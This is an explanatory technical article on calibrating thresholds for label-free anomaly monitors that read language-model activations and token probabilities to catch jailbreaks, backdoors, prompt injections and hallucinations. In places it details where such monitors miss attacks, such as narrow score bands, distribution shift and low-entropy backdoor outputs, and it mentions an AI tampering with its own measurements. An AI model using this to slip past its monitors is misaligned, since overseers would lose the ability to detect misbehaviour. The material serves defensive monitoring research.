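# Setting alarm thresholds for label-free anomaly signals inside language models

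## Internal signals and alarm decisions

A runtime monitor checks a language model's requests and responses while the model is in use, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Many monitors read only text. Others take the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, reduce them to a single score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a limit. Operators use these monitors to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), backdoors (hidden behaviour installed during training and activated by a trigger phrase) and misconduct by models working as agents. Some of these monitors learn from labelled examples of bad behaviour. Others only measure how unusual the model's internal state is, which is appealing because nobody can collect examples of an attack that does not exist yet.

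### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes, each layer has an attention step that mixes in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a small neural network that transforms the result. The numbers the layers output are the model's activations, or hidden states. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, for a total of 131,072 per token.

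After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. So a monitor can use two kinds of internal signal, the activations and the next-token probabilities.

How early a monitor can raise an alarm depends on where it takes its reading. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) take the reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) take it at the last token of the model's finished response, which gives the detector more information but is too late to prevent the response from being generated.

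### Why watch the inside

A model does harm through its output, so monitoring anything else needs a reason. The most mundane reason is cost. Having a second language model read every exchange can double the bill, whereas the first model has already computed its activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that activation probes reduce computation by six orders of magnitude and are about as accurate as medium-sized language models doing the same job.

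Companies already use activation probes and classifiers to monitor their models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model reviewer and an investigative agent.

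Another, more ambitious reason to monitor internal signals is that checking whether the output looks good may not be enough. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, assume that activations encode information beyond what the output shows. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, wants to flag outputs that a model produces "for unusual reasons", even if they look ordinary. His example is an AI that tampers with its own measurements. An output monitor would miss this because the readings look fine, but the computation that produced them may differ from the one that produces honest readings.

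In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for spotting harmful text or actions before the model produces them, and reported three negative results. They are concerned that an internal reading can reflect only the prompt or the situation. A model reading about blackmail could then get the same score as a model about to commit it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

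In this invented example, a detector scores 1,000 requests from 0 to 10, where higher means more suspicious, and someone then checks every request by hand.

| Score | Benign requests | Bad requests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 19 | 30 |
| Above 6, up to 8 | 76 | 12 |
| 6 or below | 855 | 8 |
| Total | 950 | 50 |

A case raises an alarm when its score exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 8 produces 49 alarms. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The detection rate, usually called the true-positive rate (TPR) in papers, is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 of 49, or 61%.

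With the threshold lowered to 6, the same detector catches twelve more bad requests, so the TPR rises to 84%. It also flags 76 more benign ones, so the FPR rises to 10% and precision drops to 31% (42 of 137 alarms).

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. The base rate in the table is 5%, and if bad requests were rarer, precision would be lower at the same FPR and TPR. All these figures depend on the alarm unit. The table counts requests, but an operator might prefer to count at most one alarm per conversation or per agent task, which would change every rate.

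Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for the table is about 0.89, if pairs in the same row are treated as ties and counted as half.

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what an alarm will catch. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read model internals on twelve families of jailbreak. One family, SAA, attaches an adversarial string of text to a harmful request. On the model Llama-2, a detector called MTK ranked SAA prompts above benign ones with an AUROC of 0.942. At a threshold that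 gave false alarms on 5.4% of benign prompts, it caught only 11.4% of SAA prompts. At a lower threshold, with 7.6% false alarms, it caught all of them. The SAA prompts' scores fell in a narrow range, higher than those of the great majority of benign prompts but mostly just below the first threshold.

A high AUROC can also mislead if the good and bad examples in a test differ in some incidental way, such as their format, because the detector can score very well by picking up on that difference. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of the gap between offline scores and working alarms, cites earlier work in which an AUROC of 0.998 did not establish that a detector had identified malicious content.

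### Three kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what somebody had to collect before the monitor could produce a score.

A wholly label-free score needs only the model and the input. Examples are the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is under the model. Tehabsim and colleagues used perplexity as a baseline. With a false-alarm target of 1%, it caught every SAA prompt on three of their four models, presumably because the added strings are such unlikely text. Most jailbreaks are fluent prose, however, and across all twelve jailbreak families perplexity caught only 12% to 25% on average, depending on the model, even at a looser target of 5%.

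A one-class detector learns what is normal from benign data alone and scores each new input by its distance from that norm. Min and colleagues use 200 clean examples to measure how much activations usually change from one layer to the next, and they give a high score to prompts that produce abnormal jumps. Chen and colleagues use about 206,000 safe examples per model. The term "label-free detector" covers both one-class detectors and wholly label-free ones, since neither uses examples of the behaviour it should catch. But someone still has to confirm that the benign data is benign. Part of Chen and colleagues' safe set comes from the safe portions of safety benchmarks, and identifying those portions required labels.

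A trained probe is fitted to labelled examples, both good and bad. The basic version that Tillman and Mossing describe is a logistic regression on a single layer, which converts a weighted sum of the layer's activations into a probability. The Gemini probes are more elaborate versions of this design.

Papers use the word "unsupervised" loosely for almost anything outside that last group, including these three one-class detectors. Chen and colleagues use it in their title. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies "unsupervised anomaly detection" to a network trained only on safe inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to copy a suspect model's activations and calls the training unsupervised, though the method relies on training prompts that contain no backdoor triggers.

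MTK, the detector that struggled with SAA, is harder to classify as label-free or supervised. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, fit its anomaly detector to benign prompts alone and list it among the methods that need no jailbreak training data. Yet MTK keeps a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, 800 of them malicious. At each layer it ranks the whole bank by closeness to the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest benign entries. The claim about training data is literally true, because the malicious prompts are plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. But Tehabsim and colleagues trained a supervised probe for comparison on those same 1,600 prompts, so it had the same labels to draw on as MTK.

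The prompts in the bank also strongly affect detection. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection at 0.2%. It is therefore safer to check what data went into a detector than to rely on a description such as "label-free".

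### Three jobs for data

A monitor can use data in three ways. The operator first builds the score from reference or training data. To set the threshold, the operator runs a calibration set of benign examples through the finished detector and picks the score that only, say, 5% of them exceed. The operator then uses test data to measure how well the detector and threshold work together. An entropy score needs no reference or training data, but it still needs calibration, because entropy has no built-in alarm level. Testing any detector, label-free or not, requires labelled bad cases, because benign examples provide a measure of false alarms only.

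The data used to set the threshold should be separate from the data used to fit the detector. A detector slightly overfits the examples it was fitted to, so it gives them lower scores than it would give fresh benign inputs. A threshold based on those scores is too low and causes too many alarms on ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues' description of MTK has this problem because it sets the threshold from the scores of the same benign prompts used to fit the anomaly detector, although they describe a separate calibration sample of 200 for some of their experiments.

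Min and colleagues have only 200 examples for both fitting the detector and setting its threshold. To reduce the resulting bias, they score each example with the last stage of the detector refitted on the other 199. This helps, but perhaps not completely. They aimed for a 10% false alarm rate, but in the backdoor tests the average for each model was between 12.5% and 15.7%. One possible reason is that the earlier stages, which estimate the normal mean and spread of the activations, still use all 200 examples.

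Testing on the calibration set can't validate the false positive rate (FPR), because the operator fixed that rate by choosing the threshold. If the operator set the threshold so that 10 of 200 benign prompts exceed it, the FPR on those prompts is 5%, and it would be 5% even if the signal were random numbers.

Developers also should not use test data to choose between versions of a detector. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, which they also used to set the threshold. The version that did best on the test data was often much better there than the one they kept. If they had picked that version and reported its test score, the score would have been inflated by chance.

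Changing the reference data changes every score, including those in the calibration set, so the old threshold no longer corresponds to a known FPR. This is why Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold each time they altered MTK's bank.

Even when the three sets are kept apart, they may still differ from the traffic that a deployed model receives. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or calibrate a detector and the data it meets in use. Kramár and colleagues deliberately included some in their tests, for example by using benign prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only coding prompts for the test. In Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments, MTK thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate gave about that rate on held-out prompts from the same curated collection, but 11.6% to 27.2% on prompts from real users.

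### What an operator has to settle

Anyone running one of these detectors therefore needs a threshold that holds in use. Finding the score that 5% of saved prompts exceed is quick, but it is difficult to keep the alarm rate near 5% once real users arrive and after the next model update changes the activations. Label-free detectors and trained probes both have this problem.

The operator also has to decide whether doing without labels helps or hurts on unfamiliar inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that it helps, because new attacks keep appearing and labels cover only the harms somebody has thought of, while an anomaly detector doesn't rely on a list of known harms. They concede that the main difficulty is that harmless inputs of a kind missing from the safe data can also score high, since a request in a rare language and a new jailbreak may both be far from normal.

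Evidence on how well trained probes generalise is mixed. *False Sense of Security* concludes that probing-based detection of malicious inputs "fails to generalize", but McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic data generalised robustly to varied real-world data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, and that a design change largely fixed the problem. A fair comparison between trained probes and label-free signals has to give both the same false-alarm budget, and has to count the alarms they raise on unfamiliar benign requests as well as the unfamiliar attacks they catch.

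## Choosing and computing a signal

Most label-free scores for language models measure how uncertain the model is about what to write, how spread out its activations or attention weights are, or how far its internal state lies from a benign norm. Researchers designed most of the uncertainty and spread scores to catch hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. An operator might also use one of these scores to catch jailbreaks, but the designers mostly did not test them for that purpose.

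The operator must also choose whether high scores, low scores or both trigger the alarm. A one-sided alarm triggers at only one extreme, usually when the score is high, and a two-sided alarm triggers at both. If benign scores follow a bell curve and the operator accepts a 5% FPR, a one-sided threshold for high scores sits 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. A two-sided alarm splits the 5% between the tails, which moves the thresholds out to 1.96 standard deviations, so it misses any bad case between 1.64 and 1.96 that the one-sided alarm would catch. A one-sided alarm set at the wrong extreme is much worse, because bad cases then trigger it less often than benign ones do.

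### Entropy

If $p_i$ is the next-token probability of the $i$-th token in the vocabulary, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" only four tokens have any probability worth counting: Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.125 and Perth 0.125. Their logarithms are −1, −2, −3 and −3, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. The maximum for four tokens is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. If the model gave Canberra 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.24 bits. (Many implementations use natural logarithms, which multiply every value by 0.69, so a threshold copied from one implementation to another may be in the wrong units.)

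Next-token entropy takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the probabilities in its forward pass, the run of the text through all its layers. Researchers usually read high entropy as a sign that the model cannot predict the next token well and is more likely to make something up. But entropy is also high at the start of a poem, where thousands of first words would be acceptable, and it rises when synonyms such as "big" and "large" are both likely.

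To score a whole answer, the operator has to combine its tokens. A common choice is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote,

$$-\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_T}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $q_t$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th of them, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, call this perplexity. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the more usual definition, which raises a base to that power. The two versions rank answers identically but need different thresholds.

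Length-normalised entropy uses several answers from the model to the same prompt. Each answer is scored by its average negative log-probability per token, and the entropy is the mean of these scores.

Dividing by $T$ stops long answers from scoring high just because they are long, but it also lets a long answer dilute the score of one uncertain token. Suppose a city's name contributes 1 bit and every other token contributes 0.05 bits. The one-token answer "Canberra" scores 1 bit, while a ten-token sentence containing it scores 0.145 bits, although the name is just as uncertain. Without the division, the sentence would score 1.45 bits, and a long report could score far more just by accumulating ordinary tokens. Neither version supports a single threshold for short and long answers.

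*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) demonstrated this dilution with a copying task. The model had to repeat a string that was either all 0s or all 0s except for a single 1. As the strings got longer, perplexity and mean token entropy became nearly the same in both cases. Two scores computed from attention still responded to the 1.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, also changes entropy when nothing is wrong. Sampling at a given temperature raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the Canberra example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the entropy from 1.75 to 1.19 bits, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.94. The operator can avoid this by always computing entropy at temperature 1, whatever temperature the service uses to pick tokens. That does not help with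 scores that compare several sampled answers, because temperature changes the answers themselves.

Semantic entropy is one of those scores. To compute it, the monitor draws multiple answers, clusters them by meaning, and takes the entropy of the clusters (Khazem, 2026, *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*). If six out of ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the cluster shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten mean Canberra but are worded differently, it is zero. Clustering by meaning thus removes much of the effect of harmless variation in phrasing.

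Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute, though, because the model has to generate every extra answer and something has to judge which ones mean the same. It can also be hard to threshold. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, samples five answers per question. Five answers can be split into clusters in only seven ways (all five together, four and one, three and two, and so on), so a score based only on cluster sizes has only seven possible values. If 12% of benign questions produce five answers with different meanings, any threshold that raises alarms at all has an FPR of at least 12%, and the operator can't get 5%. Weighting the clusters by the answers' probabilities gives a finer scale. Semantic entropy probes avoid the extra sampling because they are trained to predict the score from a single answer's activations.

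An entropy alarm for hallucinations should trigger only on high entropy. It will miss mistakes that the model makes consistently, because if all ten answers are "Sydney", the semantic entropy is zero. For backdoors, low entropy matters too. In Min and colleagues' tests, a trigger phrase made the model reply "You are stupid!" to an ordinary question about databases. A reply trained that thoroughly probably has very low entropy, so an alarm for high entropy would miss it.

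Which side of the threshold should raise an alarm can also depend on the data. The energy score, which is closely related to entropy, is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw token scores that the model converts to probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues averaged it over each answer and tested it on three models. On trivia questions its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.71, so wrong answers tended to score higher. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a supplied passage, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.45, so correct answers tended to score higher.

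**Entropy inside the model.** A monitor can also measure entropy before the last layer. The logit lens takes the activations $h$ at an intermediate layer and treats them as if they were the final ones:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h))$$

Here Norm is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts activations into a raw score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of this readout at three places in every layer, which gives 84 numbers for a 28-layer model: the output of the attention step, the output of the small neural network, and the running total that passes to the next layer. They expect entropy to fall in a coordinated way through the layers when an answer is well supported, and to stay higher and less stable when it is not.

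TriLens computes the entropies without labels but feeds them to a classifier that needs labels for training. An operator who wanted a label-free version would have to choose a layer or average over all of them. Yang and colleagues found that the most informative depth varied with both the model and the dataset. Using labelled answers to pick the best layer would mean the method was no longer label-free.

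TriLens needs only one forward pass, but its readouts can take more computation than the pass itself. On Llama-3-8B, each readout multiplies 4,096 activations by a matrix with about 128,000 columns, which takes roughly 525 million multiplications. The 96 readouts for one token take about 50 billion, compared with about 8 billion for that token's ordinary forward pass. Reading one token at the end of a long prompt adds little to the total, but reading every token would take several times as much computation as running the model.

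### Spectral statistics

Spectral statistics summarise a matrix by its eigenvalues. For a covariance matrix, which records how quantities vary together, each eigenvalue measures how much variation lies along one of the matrix's main directions. Take two quantities that each have a variance of 1 and have a covariance of 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. So 95% of the variation lies along the direction in which the two quantities rise and fall together. If the covariance were 0.1, the eigenvalues would be 1.1 and 0.9 and the variation would be spread almost evenly. Published scores reduce eigenvalues to one number in several ways:

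| Summary | Covariance 0.9 | Covariance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean natural log of the eigenvalues | −0.83 | −0.01 |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues' shares, in bits | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Larger eigenvalue divided by smaller | 19 | 1.2 |

**EigenScore** uses the mean logarithm. Chen, Liu and colleagues sample $K$ answers to the same question, with $K$ = 10 in their main experiments, and represent each answer by its last token's activations in the middle layer. From each of these lists they subtract the list's own average. They then build a $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma$ whose entries measure how closely each pair of answers' activations match, and compute

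$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is 0.001 and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. With two answers, the table's left column corresponds to similar answers and its right column to dissimilar ones. A high EigenScore therefore means that the answers disagree, much like a high semantic entropy, but no separate model has to compare their meanings.

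A threshold applies only to one model, one layer and one value of the small constant $\alpha$, because the score depends on both $\alpha$ and the size of the activations. When two answers are identical, $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so only $\alpha$ keeps the score finite, and the result is −3.1 with $\alpha$ = 0.001 but −4.3 with $\alpha$ = 0.0001. Doubling every activation multiplies the covariances by four and adds about 1.39 to the score of two dissimilar answers, which is more than the gap between the table's columns.

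Chen, Liu and colleagues also clip extreme activations before computing the score, to reduce overconfident answers. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 1.8 percentage points. They set the clipping limits from a memory bank of 3,000 token activations that they update during testing, so the same question can get a different score depending on what users asked before it. Fixing the limits before calibration would remove that source of drift.

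In the original experiments, EigenScore's performance depended heavily on sampling temperature and fell sharply above 1. Its AUROCs on four question-answering datasets ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. In Li, Fang and colleagues' benchmark, its average AUROC over question-answering datasets was only 0.59 to 0.64, depending on the model. That benchmark used five answers sampled at temperature 1.0, where the original experiments used ten at 0.5. It also used newer models and mostly different datasets, so it is hard to know which difference lowered the scores.

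*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* describes a related method called LLM-Check, which requires less computation because it uses the covariance between tokens within a single response and needs no extra answers. LLM-Check performed poorly in Yang and colleagues' comparison, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.59 in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

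**Laplacian eigenvalues** come from attention instead of hidden states. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, and each head produces a table of weights showing how much every token draws on itself and on each earlier token. This table describes a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as links. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, compute the graph's Laplacian,

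$$L = D - A$$

where $A$ is the attention table and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the average attention that each token receives from itself and the tokens after it. Since tokens cannot draw on later tokens, every entry above the diagonal is zero and the eigenvalues are simply the diagonal entries. A token that receives 0.35 on average and gives itself 0.40 has an eigenvalue of −0.05. Binkowski and colleagues suspect that hallucinations involve bottlenecks in the flow of information, which a Laplacian can reveal.

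Binkowski and colleagues' detector is a trained probe, though. It collects the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, compresses them to 512 numbers and fits a logistic regression to labelled answers. Their comparison with AttentionScore, an older label-free method, gives some idea of how much the labels contribute. AttentionScore adds up the log-determinants of the attention tables, and its AUROC was 0.49 to 0.59, close to guessing. When they gave the same log-determinants to a logistic regression without adding them up, the AUROC rose to between 0.69 and 0.85, probably because some heads point in opposite directions and cancel out in a plain sum.

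**Random-matrix diagnostics** compare eigenvalues with what chance would produce. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix tend to be spaced apart, whereas many independent random numbers would be nearly equal. One way to distinguish these patterns is to divide the smaller of each pair of adjacent gaps by the larger, then average the ratios. For example, eigenvalues of 1, 2 and 2.5 have gaps of 1 and 0.5, so their ratio is 0.5. The average ratio is about 0.536 for random symmetric matrices and 0.386 for independent values.

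Khazem averages the attention tables in each layer, makes the result symmetric and computes the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. On general questions, correct answers had spectra closer to the random-matrix pattern, and hallucinated answers had spectra closer to the independent one. The label-free score measures the departure from the random-matrix pattern, averaged over $N$ layers:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\int_0^{2\pi}\big(g_\ell(t) - G(t)\big)^2 dt, \qquad g_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left|\sum_{k} e^{-it\lambda_k}\right|^2$$

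Here $n$ is the number of tokens and the $\lambda_k$ are the layer's eigenvalues, rescaled so their average spacing is about 1. The curve $g_\ell(t)$ describes their spacing, and $G(t)$ is the average curve for random matrices of the same size. The mean AUROC was 0.71 across six models and six datasets. A probe trained on a larger set of spectral features reached 0.76.

The score needs only one forward pass, but the time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the text's length. Khazem reports about 12 milliseconds per layer for texts of up to 512 tokens. With cubic growth, 4,096 tokens would take about 6 seconds per layer. Texts shorter than roughly 16 tokens yield too few eigenvalues, which makes the score noisy.

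Its direction also reverses between tasks. Hallucinated answers departed further from the random-matrix pattern than correct ones on four question-answering datasets, but correct answers departed further on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH-500. Khazem points out that a single bit of calibration data per task can fix the direction. That bit has to come from labelled answers, so an operator without labels cannot set it. A two-sided alarm would not solve the problem on mixed traffic either, because high scores and low scores would each include both correct and wrong answers. The operator would need to sort requests by task and set a threshold for each.

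*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses a different random baseline. Its detector, EigenTrack, computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the most recent tokens' activations. It compares them with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of the covariance of pure noise. These noise eigenvalues spread over a range that depends on the number of samples. For 25 independent quantities with variance 1, the law puts them between 0.25 and 2.25 with 100 samples and between 0.56 and 1.56 with 400, so changing the number of tokens is enough to change the spectrum.

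Ettori expects healthy activations to have a few dominant eigenvalues and hallucinating ones to drift towards the pattern that random-matrix theory predicts for noise. In EigenTrack, a small departure from that baseline is therefore suspicious, whereas in Khazem's score for general questions a large departure is suspicious. Assuming that a larger departure is always worse would get EigenTrack's signal backwards. EigenTrack computes 22 spectral features, including the eigenvalue entropy and gap ratios from the table above, and feeds them to a small recurrent network, which learns the direction from labelled examples.

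**Attention sinks** make ordinary spectra of attention tables harder to interpret. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token almost regardless of what it is. Viganò and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where every token attends only to the first, the square of the table's largest singular value (a quantity related to an eigenvalue) equals the number of tokens. This value reflects only the length of the text, but it can be mistaken for a strong signal.

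Their remedy is to weight each token by the average attention it receives. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is then always 1 and carries no information about individual tokens. They measure how evenly the whole spectrum is spread with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when all $n$ eigenvalues are equal and $1/n$ when only one is above zero. Their uncertainty score, which needs no labels and only one forward pass, detects a collapse in this ratio in selected heads, so a low ratio should trigger the alarm. The lowest possible ratio still depends on length, and is 0.1 for ten tokens and 0.001 for a thousand.

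### Distance and drift

A one-class detector could use ordinary distance from its benign examples, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the new activation vector and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the benign ones. Suppose the benign activations have just two dimensions, a mean of (0, 0) and the covariance matrix from the example above, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the centre in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The first point fits the benign pattern, in which both numbers rise together, and the second breaks it.

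The average squared distance of a benign point equals the number of dimensions, so a distance of about 64 is normal on a layer with 4,096 activations. The covariance matrix for a layer that size has 8.4 million distinct entries, which makes it hard to estimate. Many detectors therefore use a diagonal version, which divides each dimension by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonal version would give both points the same distance, 1.41.

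A distance alarm should normally be one-sided, firing only when the distance is high. Because deviations are squared, an unusually low activation raises the distance as much as an unusually high one.

Many harmless things also raise the anomaly score. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations at each layer of three older language models. They scored new sentences by how improbable their activations were, which is equivalent to squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The score largely tracked how rare the words were in the lower layers, but less so in higher layers. It also depended on sentence length, because they summed the scores of all the tokens. This didn't matter in their experiments, which compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, but it would be a problem for a monitor with a single threshold. However, grammatical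 but implausible sentences, such as one in which the customer served the waitress, did not stand out at any intermediate layer.

**Clusters of features.** A single mean describes benign traffic poorly when the traffic contains several distinct kinds of request. If half the benign activations lie near −5 and half near 5, the mean is 0, and a strange input at 0 looks normal because its distance from the mean is zero. A detector can instead group the benign examples into clusters and score a new input by its distance to the nearest cluster centre.

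Some detectors do this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few features are active. Individual features often correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or computer code. If the cluster centres are $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the score is the distance from $f$ to the nearest centre, $\min_j \lVert f - c_j \rVert$.

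Computing this signal takes one forward pass and a small additional computation, but someone first has to train an autoencoder for the specific model and layer. It is hard to set one threshold for all clusters because some are tighter than others. Coding questions may form a tight cluster and creative writing a loose one, so a distance that is anomalous for coding can be ordinary for creative writing. Benign topics missing from the reference data have no cluster of their own, so they score high.

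**Change between layers.** To find abnormal jumps between layers, Min and colleagues subtract the activations $h_\ell$ of each layer from those of the next and compute a diagonal Mahalanobis distance:

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2$$

The means $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviations $\sigma_\ell$ come from the 200 clean examples. Dividing by $\sigma_\ell$ gives extra weight to dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, the dimensions where the most informative anomalies appeared.

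Min and colleagues then convert each layer's $s_\ell$ into a number of standard deviations above or below its clean average, because distances at some layers are naturally larger. They combine the resulting numbers, 32 for Llama-3-8B, into the final score using a second Mahalanobis distance, which unlike the first accounts for correlations. Two hundred examples are few even for a 32-by-32 covariance matrix, so they use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the noisy estimate towards a simpler matrix. The calculation needs one pass over the prompt and changes the model's speed by less than 0.1%.

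Combining all the layers helps because different attacks show up at different depths. Jailbreaks caused their largest anomalies in early layers, backdoors mostly in the later half of the model, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes) mostly in between.

Min and colleagues also checked whether injected prompts scored high just because they were longer. They compared each clean prompt with the same prompt plus an injected instruction. In all eight combinations of model and setting, longer additions were associated with smaller increases in the score, so length did not explain the detections.

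The clean examples have to resemble the traffic. A general set of instructions did not work as calibration data for an email assistant or for answering questions about code. With matched data, an email prompt scored 3.52 on Llama-3-8B, below the threshold of 5.15, and 19.02 with an added instruction to answer in cipher. But one coding question scored 4.24 when clean and only 3.65 with malicious code added. An alarm that flags only high scores could not have caught that attack at any threshold without also flagging the clean version.

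The score can also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.57 on Llama-3-8B, 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma was most accurate on the quarter of questions with the highest scores. Min and colleagues suggest that a hallucination spreads out the profile of layer scores rather than moving it away from its normal centre, as an attack does. On Llama-3-8B, the layer scores varied more for wrong answers than for right ones, but on Gemma-2-9B there was no clear difference in spread.

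The table below lists what each signal needs before calibration, where "None" means no reference or training data.

| Signal | Data needed | Cost | Main nuisance factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | None | No extra forward pass | Open-ended prompts |
| Length-normalised entropy | None | Several sampled answers | Answer length and temperature |
| Semantic entropy | None | Several sampled answers and comparisons of meaning | Temperature |
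| Layer-wise entropy (TriLens) | Labelled answers | One pass and three vocabulary readouts per layer | Best layer varies |
| EigenScore | None, apart from activations for clipping | Several sampled answers | Temperature and size of activations |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | Labelled answers | One pass with attention tables | Type of question |
| Random-matrix deviation | None for the score; labels to fix its direction | One pass and a calculation that grows with the cube of length | Type of task |
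| EigenTrack | Labelled examples | Activations from each generation step and a small network | Number of tokens in the window |
| Participation ratio of attention | None | One pass with attention tables | Text length |
| Mahalanobis distance | Benign examples | One pass | Rare words and unfamiliar topics |
| Nearest autoencoder cluster | Benign examples and a trained autoencoder | One pass and the autoencoder | Topics missing from the benign data |
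| Change between layers | 200 benign examples | One pass over the prompt | Mismatch between calibration data and traffic |

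## Deciding how many false alarms are affordable

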